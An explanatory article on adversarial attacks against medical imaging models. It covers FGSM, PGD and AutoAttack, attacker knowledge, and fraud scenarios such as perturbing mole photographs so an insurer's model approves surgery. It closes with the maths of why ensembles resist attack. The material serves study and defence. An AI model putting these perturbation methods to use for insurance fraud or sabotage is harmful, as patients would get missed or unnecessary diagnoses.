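# Ensembles and feature fusion as a defence against adversarial attacks on medical imaging models

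## How a small change to an image changes a model's answer

Neural networks can read chest X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions, in some tasks about as well as specialists. An adversarial attack on such a network is a deliberate change to the image, too small for a clinician to notice, that makes the network give a wrong diagnosis. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) shows that such changes can flip the diagnoses of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images that look the same as before.

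Some proposed defences combine several models. In an ensemble, each model makes a prediction, and a rule such as averaging or voting merges the predictions into one. Feature fusion instead joins the models' internal descriptions of the image before any prediction is made, and a single classifier trained on the joined description gives the diagnosis. With both methods, researchers hope a perturbation that misleads one model will not mislead the others. They disagree about whether this holds against an attacker who targets the combined system, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenters attacked it.

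NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. Adversarial perturbations are evasion attacks, which alter the images a model receives once it is in use but leave the model itself unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training data, so the finished model is faulty from the start.

Wholly synthetic images are another related but separate problem. A scan made by a generative model has no original, so there is no change to measure. If the scan shows a convincing tumour, a model that reports a tumour has read the image correctly, and the deception lies in where the image came from. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) likewise excludes any change large enough to alter what an image means.

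### From pixels to a diagnosis

A network receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a list of 50,176 numbers, which the network passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and applies a simple non-linear function (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The most common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

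After many layers, the numbers reflect patterns that were useful in training, such as an edge, a texture or a patch of unusual density, rather than single pixels. These numbers are called features, and the part of the network that produces them is the feature extractor. The last part, the head, turns the features into one score, or logit, for each possible diagnosis. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. If the logits are 2 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12, and the model answers "pneumonia".

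Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In this example, the loss for a patient who has pneumonia is 0.13. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be 2.13. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Training then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

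An attacker also uses backpropagation, but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead. A single backward pass through the network produces all 50,176 numbers in this gradient, one for each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the number is positive, brightening the pixel pushes the model towards error; if it is negative, darkening the pixel does.

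Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how changes too faint to see can add up across many pixels to a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε, and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε, changes the score by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.01 and 50,176 pixels, the score changes by about 5. In the pneumonia example, reducing the gap between the logits by that amount would take it from 2 to −3 and lower the probability of pneumonia from 0.88 to about 0.05.

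Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, random changes of ±ε typically move the score by ε·m·√n, which is about 0.02 here, or 224 times less than the adversarial change. Training on random noise also gave little protection in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Two networks trained on noisy images of handwritten digits misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of images perturbed along the gradient, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Random noise is also inadequate for testing a model's resistance to attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases, whereas an attacker searches for the failure deliberately.

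The multiplication argument treats the network as if it were linear, and researchers disagree about how far that holds. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, meaning that its input space is divided into regions with a different linear function in each. On Goodfellow and colleagues' account, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite, with more region boundaries along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the wrong class rises in nearly a straight line between the original and the adversarial image, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a path made of many short segments can still be almost straight. The multiplication argument explains reasonably well why tiny changes add up, but it is probably not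 a complete explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

### How large is small?

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation as the distance between the original and the altered image. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. The two can rank perturbations in opposite ways. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. Changing every pixel of a 50,176-pixel image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of 2.24. Neither accurately measures what a human eye notices, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

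The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, numbered from 0 to 255, so under L∞ a budget of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale lets an attacker change each pixel by about 2.6 levels. The image file can store only whole levels, so an attacker who saves the result can change each pixel by at most 2 levels without exceeding the budget. Carlini and Wagner stress that rounding can undo a very fine perturbation, and they count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

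CT images often store 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 grey levels. If the 0-to-1 scale covers that full range, the same 0.01 corresponds to about 41 levels. If the software first keeps only a band of 400 levels and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, then 0.01 is 4 levels. Papers also differ in notation. In work on 8-bit photographs, "ε = 8" means 8/255, or about 0.031.

### Following the gradient: FGSM and PGD

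The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest attack that uses the gradient. In symbols:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial one and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function turns each non-zero entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so the attack changes the corresponding pixel by ε, the maximum allowed, in a single step. It then sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. With ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

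This is the untargeted form, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer, computes the loss for that class and changes the pixels to lower that loss. The two forms are the same for a model with only two possible outputs, because there is only one wrong answer.

FGSM has an obvious weakness: it uses the gradient at the original image, and that gradient may no longer be right a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It runs as follows:

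1. Start from a random point within the budget, so that each pixel begins somewhere between ε below and ε above its original value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: return any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
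5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, commonly between 7 and 100.

With a budget of 0.01 and a step of 0.0025, a pixel that starts at its original value of 0.500 reaches 0.510 after four upward steps. A fifth step would bring it to 0.5125, so the projection returns it to 0.510. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel's value can decrease again, which FGSM does not allow. Medical papers also use the procedure without the random start, under the names I-FGSM and BIM (basic iterative method).

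Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar values of the loss, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture was a little optimistic. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the image.

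### Stronger tests: Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong answer, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging image within a fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that stays positive until the target class has the highest logit. A search over the relative weight of these two terms finds a balance at which the attack succeeds with little distortion. Carlini and Wagner tested it on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image.

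Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not shrink as the model grows more confident. FAB, like Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

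Croce and Hein ran this battery of attacks on 49 published models whose defences use no randomness. All but one had lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One model's accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the full battery. Gaps like this are a sign of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker even though perturbations that fool the model still exist.

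AutoAttack cannot run unchanged on a medical imaging model that chooses only between "pneumonia" and "healthy". Its second PGD variant divides by a quantity that involves the third- and fourth-highest logits, and this model has only two. A paper that reports AutoAttack results for such a model must have replaced that variant or left it out, and should say which.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights of every model, the rule that combines them and any other defence. A grey-box attacker knows the base model but not the defence built around it. For example, the attacker might have the weights of a public network but not know that a hospital combines it with four others. A black-box attacker knows neither the base model nor the defence, and can only send images to the system and read its answers, or attack a substitute model.

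Authors use these labels differently, so anyone comparing papers has to check what the attacker knew and could access. NIST applies "gray-box" to a range of partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, reserve it for attacks that use a perturbation generator with full access to the target model while the generator is being trained and none afterwards. They also divide black-box attacks into two types, depending on whether the attacker can query the target.

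With query access, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and recording how the output probabilities shift. Without it, the attacker must rely on transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. Transfer is common but uneven. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one that had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed images with their correct labels). Perturbations computed on the ordinary model caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while those computed on the adversarially trained model caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. An attacker can make transfer more likely by using a setting in Carlini and Wagner's method to search for images that the first model misclassifies with higher confidence. Images produced this way on an undefended network also fooled a distilled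 one.

Most attack research on medical images assumes a white-box attacker, according to Dong and colleagues, who consider black-box settings closer to clinical practice. Carlini and colleagues argue that defences should still be tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Cryptographers have followed the same principle since the nineteenth century, because the design of a system can leak. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except to show that the defence fails even then. Computing a perturbation on one member of an ensemble and then trying it on the whole ensemble is a weak test of this kind.

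Even with full access to the weights, a serious test of a defence requires an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. Running PGD with its default settings on a new defence does not qualify. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers attacked thirteen defences and broke them all. For each one, they read the paper for possible weak points, wrote a new loss function on which gradient descent might succeed, and revised it after each failed attempt. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts this result in a review of a decade in which adaptive attackers broke one proposed defence after another. Adversarial training has held up better, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

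### Reading a robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. When there are several attacks, an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but 40% if the attacker can choose between them for each image.

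Any such figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. How much the choice of attack matters is plain from a single network that Mądry and colleagues hardened by adversarial training and tested on CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 8/255 throughout:

| Attack | Model on which the perturbation was computed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
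| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy, also hardened | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on unaltered images only | 86.0% |

This network keeps 86.0% accuracy under PGD when the attacker has only an ordinary, unhardened copy to work with, and 45.8% when the attacker has the network itself, so a paper could truthfully report either figure. Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to reduce the accuracy of a model from the same work to 44.04%. This small further drop suggests that the original white-box test was fair.

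The budget needs the same scrutiny. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of ε = 0.7. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 or more can turn every image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a diagnosis, so the 70% reflected how poor FGSM is at large budgets.

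## What an attack on diagnostic imaging could do

To attack a diagnostic model, someone needs a motive for causing a wrong answer and a way to alter the image before the model processes it. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, found many such motives in American health care, above all in insurance. Insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to check them. Doctors and hospitals earn more when insurers approve claims, while insurers save money by denying them. Manipulation is already common without adversarial images. In upcoding, for example, a provider bills for a more expensive service than it delivered.

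### Insurance fraud and drug trials

Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could submit photographs of other patients' melanomas, but the insurer could catch this by checking that each photograph shows the right patient. An adversarially perturbed photograph of the patient's own mole would pass that check. In a demonstration by Finlayson and colleagues, a model classified a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after the perturbation.

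The 2018 preprint *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. He did this without AI, but adversarial perturbations could help someone like him get past an automated check. They would probably choose borderline moles, on which specialists disagree, so that no reviewer could show that the model's answer was wrong.

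Insurers could cheat too. If a rule required an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), the insurer could perturb mildly positive images so that the model classified them as negative, and pay for fewer operations.

Drug companies may have more money at stake than either. The preprint cites an estimate that cancer drugs earn a median of $1.67 billion within four years of approval. Regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure trial results, such as the amount of tumour visible on a CT scan. If they allowed this, a company could perturb only the scans taken after treatment, so that the tumours appear to have shrunk. Finlayson and colleagues add that some people might do this to rescue a borderline result for a drug they believe could save lives.

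### Sabotage and extortion

A saboteur may not care which wrong answers the model gives. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes the radiologist Mickael Tordjman as saying that hackers might enter a hospital's network and insert synthetic images to change diagnoses or cause chaos. Perturbed images could serve the same purposes. An extortionist might alter some of the scans in an archive and demand payment for revealing which ones.

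Criminals can extort money more simply, however, because anyone able to overwrite a hospital's images can usually encrypt them and demand a ransom without knowing anything about the diagnostic model. Attacks on hospitals' computer systems are already frequent. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen) counts at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at healthcare providers in the EU in 2024. Perturbations make more sense for an attacker who wants to keep the manipulation hidden, so fraud is a more convincing motive than extortion.

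### Reaching the image

The access an attacker needs depends on the motive, and so does the chance that an honest person will also look at the image:

| Attacker | Aim | Access needed | Does a person also read the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician or clinic | Payment for an unnecessary procedure | The camera or scanner, or the file before it goes to the insurer | Yes, but the reader may be the attacker |
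| Insurer | Fewer expensive procedures | Its own servers, or a cloud service that it controls | The treating doctor, who can dispute the answer |
| Trial sponsor | Approval of a drug | The trial's image archive | Possibly an auditor |
| Saboteur or extortionist | Harm, disruption or a ransom | The hospital's network or archive, or an outside cloud service | Usually, unless the model works alone |

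The first three attackers already handle the images as part of their work. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, expect outsiders to need a security breach to reach them. They cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. An attacker who can view these images cannot necessarily change them, but could use them to train a substitute model. Hardner (2026), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk*, reports a warning from two American radiology societies that an outside cloud or AI supplier can become a single point of failure. An intruder there might reach images from many hospitals at once.

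Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist could carry out an attack without access to computers, by sticking a patterned patch on the lens of a retinal camera so that the model classifies every photograph as diseased. They tested patches only by adding them to digital images. Patches computed on a separately trained model cut accuracy to below 10% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Such a patch is easy to see, so it would work only where nobody checks the pictures.

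No perturbation attack on a working clinical imaging system appears to be on public record. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research in any field. Seven years later, the RSNA release describes tampering with X-rays as a risk but mentions no actual case.

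A lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. A successful attack leaves an ordinary-looking image and a wrong answer, and models also give wrong answers without being attacked. A hospital that keeps no trustworthy copy of the original image would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

### From an altered image to a harmed patient

An attack on a retinal photograph could cause a model to miss serious disease. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. Suppose a patient's retinopathy is bad enough to need a specialist, but malware on the clinic's network perturbs her photograph before it reaches the model. The model reports no serious disease, so the clinic tells her to return for her next routine screening instead of referring her to an ophthalmologist.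 The disease progresses, and she may lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved.

The clinic could catch the error before it harmed her. Finlayson and colleagues propose that hospitals store a hash of each image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. If the file that reaches the model has a different hash from the original, the image has been altered. This works only if the attacker cannot also replace the stored hash, and it would not detect a patch on the lens, because the original image already includes the patch. The clinic could also have a specialist read a random sample of the negative results. The specialist would still see the signs of disease, because the perturbation is too faint to hide them. If neither check caught the error, the next screening might find the retinopathy, but only after a delay.

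The dishonest dermatologist's attack produces a false finding. He perturbs the photograph of a harmless mole so that the insurer's model classifies it as malignant, and the insurer pays for removing the mole. The patient has an unnecessary operation, with a scar and some risk of infection, and may spend weeks believing she has cancer.

Human review at the clinic doesn't prevent this attack, because the dermatologist reading the image is the attacker. A hash helps only if the camera sends it directly to the insurer, so that the dermatologist can't change it. The insurer could ask its own doctor to look at the photograph, but if the mole is borderline, that doctor may have no grounds to object. A laboratory test of the removed tissue would show that the mole was harmless, but too late to spare this patient the removal. An insurer that compared laboratory results with its model's answers might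 still notice a clinic where moles the model classified as malignant repeatedly turn out to be benign.

### Are medical models easier to fool?

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three models: one for diabetic retinopathy, one for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and one for melanoma. All three used ResNet-50, a standard network design, and were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, before being trained on medical images. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 87.6% to 94.9%. A white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.02 reduced it to 0% for all three. When the team instead computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of each model, accuracy was 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin images.

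Much smaller perturbations can be enough. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 models on the same three kinds of image. A white-box PGD attack that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the full range, or one grey level in an 8-bit image, reduced accuracy from 91.03% to 0.00% on retinal photographs, from 93.99% to 0.00% on chest X-rays and from 87.62% to 0.43% on skin images.

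Ma and colleagues showed clearly that tiny perturbations can defeat undefended medical models. They also concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which they said often need a perturbation budget above 8/255, but their experiments do not establish that medical models are more fragile than others. They took the figure for photographs from another team's targeted attacks. Their own attacks on medical models were untargeted, which is easier, and the main models had only two possible classes.

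PGD attacks on chest X-ray models, using a budget of only 0.3/255, left accuracy at 0.56% when there were two possible diagnoses and 0.08% when there were four. Rounding would erase changes this small in an 8-bit image, so the attacker would need a file format with finer grey levels or a way to feed unrounded values directly into the model.

Ma and colleagues attribute the models' vulnerability mainly to the size of the networks. When a large network is trained on a fairly simple medical task, its loss can rise very steeply around each image, so a small change to the image causes a large error. Their plots show the loss rising more steeply around medical images than around everyday photographs. But every medical model they attacked was a ResNet-50, so the experiments did not test whether a smaller network would be safer.

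The same paper also found that simple detectors examining the network's internal features could separate perturbed from unaltered medical images almost perfectly. However, the attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they were designed to fool only the diagnostic model and not the detector.

### Shared pretraining helps attacks transfer

Most people who want to cheat a hospital or an insurer would not have the model's weights. Bortsova and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker cannot even query the target model and has to develop the attack on a substitute model, relying on it to transfer. They tested how similar the two models must be for such an attack to work, using about 89,000 retinal photographs, 112,000 chest X-rays and 328,000 small images of lymph node tissue. They trained Inception-v3 and Densenet-121 networks, both from scratch and with ImageNet pretraining.

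They measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased image than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0 means that the model ranks every such pair the wrong way round. The figures below are averages over FGSM and PGD, with a budget equal to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale:

| Target and substitute | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
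|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target trained from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both trained from scratch, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both trained from scratch, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, attacks transferred much better when the target and the attacker's substitute had both been pretrained on ImageNet, even if their designs differed. When the two models shared a design, an attack on a pretrained retinal model reduced its AUC to 0.00 if the substitute was also pretrained, but only to 0.80 if the substitute was trained from scratch. On tissue images, pretraining both models mostly made attacks transfer less well. Pretraining had not improved accuracy on those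 images, and Bortsova and colleagues suspect that models resemble one another more when they keep more of what they learned from ImageNet.

The transferred attacks in the 2018 preprint worked so well partly because the target and the substitute were both ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, which made the attacker's task unusually easy. A hospital that combines several models with the same pretraining may get less protection than it would expect from that many models.

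The attack also worked better when the substitute had trained on the same images as the target. For retinal models trained from scratch with the same design, the target's AUC under attack was 0.44 with the same training images, 0.56 when the substitute had trained on an equal number of images of other patients, and 0.75 with half as many.

Bortsova and colleagues dispute the claim that medical models are easy to attack. When they varied the perturbation budget on models trained from scratch, transferred perturbations became visible before they did the most damage. But a pretrained retinal model fell to an AUC of 0.00 at the budget used in the table, where they described the changes to retinal photographs as almost imperceptible. They judged visibility themselves by comparing original and altered images side by side, and recommended a blinded study with medical experts.

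They advise developers to use private training data, avoid standard designs where accuracy allows, and publish less about how a system works. This would make it harder to build a good substitute model, but it would give no protection once the details leaked. They recommend secrecy only alongside other defences, and want the methods and data used to test a system to remain public.

### Would a radiologist notice?

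A radiologist can catch a model's error without noticing the perturbation that caused it. If the model reports a mammogram as normal but the radiologist sees a tumour, the disagreement is a warning. This protection depends on the radiologist reading the image independently rather than simply accepting the model's answer.

An attacker can avoid the disagreement by changing what the image shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained generative networks to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. These alterations are far larger than the perturbations in the experiments above. The team had 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women and tested the diagnostic model on 438 of the images. The model classified 363 correctly, but altered versions of those images fooled it in 251 cases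 (69.1%). Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and adding it worked in 209 of 319.

Five breast radiologists then classified 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, fake or uncertain. They correctly identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images and between 61% and 100% of the real ones. Zhou and colleagues then showed them 100 pairs of original and altered images, each with a third picture marking the differences, and repeated the test on new mammograms. The share of fakes they caught rose from 51% to 65% for one radiologist and from 35% to 51% for another. It fell from 44% to 27% for the least experienced, and barely changed for the other two. The radiologist who reached 65% also recognised fewer of the real images, 49% compared with 65% before. Nobody asked the radiologists for a diagnosis, so the study does not show how often altered images would have led them to treat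 a patient wrongly.

A study published in *Radiology* in March 2026 used entirely computer-generated X-rays. According to RSNA, 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half real and half synthetic. One set contained images of various body parts made with ChatGPT, and the other contained chest X-rays made with RoentGen, a specialised model. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images, which would be 7 of the 17. After learning that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience.

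These results concern fabricated images, so they don't measure how well a diagnostic model resists adversarial perturbations. They are relevant to fraud and sabotage, where an attacker could use either method. Combining several models would not help against a fabricated fracture, since every model might correctly report the fracture shown in the image.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

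Finlayson and colleagues weigh whether regulators should act before anyone has documented an attack. Early rules could make systems more resilient, and hospitals are slow to change their software. The 2018 preprint mentions one update of diagnostic codes that took up to 15 years and cost major health centres as much as $20 million each. But early rules might guard against the wrong threats and delay useful tools. Finlayson and colleagues think banning vulnerable models until they are robust could do more harm than good. They prefer modest steps such as hashing images at capture.

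In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a list of each device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* explains what evidence to submit, including an analysis of likely threats and security test results. Draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI also names model evasion, in which altered inputs cause wrong answers, as a threat for manufacturers to consider.

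Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A manufacturer could cite an ensemble as its protective measure, but Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks the ensemble must withstand, and it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

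Professional guidance deals mostly with ordinary cybersecurity. In August 2025, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and the American College of Radiology (ACR) issued a white paper, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, which was also presented at SIIM's 2026 annual meeting. The white paper covers access to data, physical security and recovery after an attack, and replaces guidance from 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. Such measures could keep an outsider away from the image archive, but they would do little to prevent an attack by a dermatologist who owns the camera.

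In 2026 the two societies also approved standards for using AI in imaging, which cover choosing tools, testing them before use and monitoring their performance, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. Monitoring might reveal an attack that changed many diagnoses at once, but it would probably miss a fraudster who altered a few borderline images a month.

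## Why several models can be harder to fool than one

Fooling several models at once may take a larger perturbation than fooling one. How much larger depends mainly on the models' gradients. If the same small change to the pixels lowers every model's confidence in the right diagnosis, the attacker can fool them all with a perturbation no larger than one model requires. If each model is sensitive to a different change, the attacker has to divide the allowed perturbation among those changes. For models with linear scores, the difference can be calculated exactly.

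### Averaging linear scores

Suppose K models each score an image by a weighted sum of its pixels plus a constant. The diagnosis is correct if the score is positive and wrong if it is negative. An image's score is called its margin, m. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, and its length, G, is the fastest rate at which the score can fall. An attacker who moves the image an L2 distance d against the gradient lowers the score by G·d, so the smallest perturbation that flips the answer has length m/G. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses the same ratio of score to weight length for linear classifiers.

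Now give all K models the same margin and the same gradient length, and let every pair of gradients have the same cosine, ρ. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are orthogonal (at right angles). Averaging the scores leaves the margin at m but can shorten the gradient. The squared length of the sum of the K gradients contains K terms of size G² and K(K − 1) cross terms of size ρG². Dividing by K² and taking the square root gives:

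length of the averaged gradient = G · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The smallest perturbation that flips the average is m divided by this length. With a margin of 1 and a gradient length of 2, a perturbation of 0.50 flips any one model. Three models together do better unless their gradients are identical:

| Pairwise cosine ρ | Length of the averaged gradient, 3 models | Smallest perturbation, 3 models | Smallest perturbation, unlimited models |
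|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1.15 | 0.87 | No ceiling |

Extra models soon add little if their gradients are partly aligned. At ρ = 0.5, going from three models to ten raises the distance only from 0.61 to 0.67, and it stays below 0.71 however many models are added. With orthogonal gradients, the distance grows in proportion to √K, so doubling it takes four times as many models.

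Gradients that partly oppose each other would make the ensemble even harder to fool, but the gradients of accurate models can oppose each other only to a limited extent. If three gradients of equal length point 120 degrees apart, they cancel completely. No perturbation can then flip the average, but the averaged score is also the same for every image, so it is useless for diagnosis.

The calculation uses L2 distance, while most of the attacks described so far limit the largest change to any pixel (L∞). Under that limit, orthogonal gradients don't guarantee that averaging helps. If three models each use a different third of the image, their gradients are orthogonal because no pixel affects more than one model. But an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can attack all three thirds at full strength, and the average flips at the same ε as a single model. Averaging helps under L∞ when the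 models use the same pixels but brightening a pixel raises some models' scores for the diagnosis and lowers others', so that their weights cancel. If the models' weights at each pixel are unrelated, the gain is again roughly √K.

*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) uses the same cancellation to explain why a weighted sum of deep networks might resist attack better than the individual networks. It also notes that equal weights cannot guarantee this improvement when there are only a few models to choose from.

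### Averaging or voting

A majority vote is easier to attack than the average in this example, because the attacker needs to flip only two of the three models. When the gradients are orthogonal, moving 0.50 along each of two gradients covers a total distance of √(0.50² + 0.50²) = 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the average. In the average, the untouched third model still contributes its full margin, so the attacker has to push the other two further to outweigh it. At ρ = 0.5 the distances are closer, at 0.58 for the vote and 0.61 for the average.

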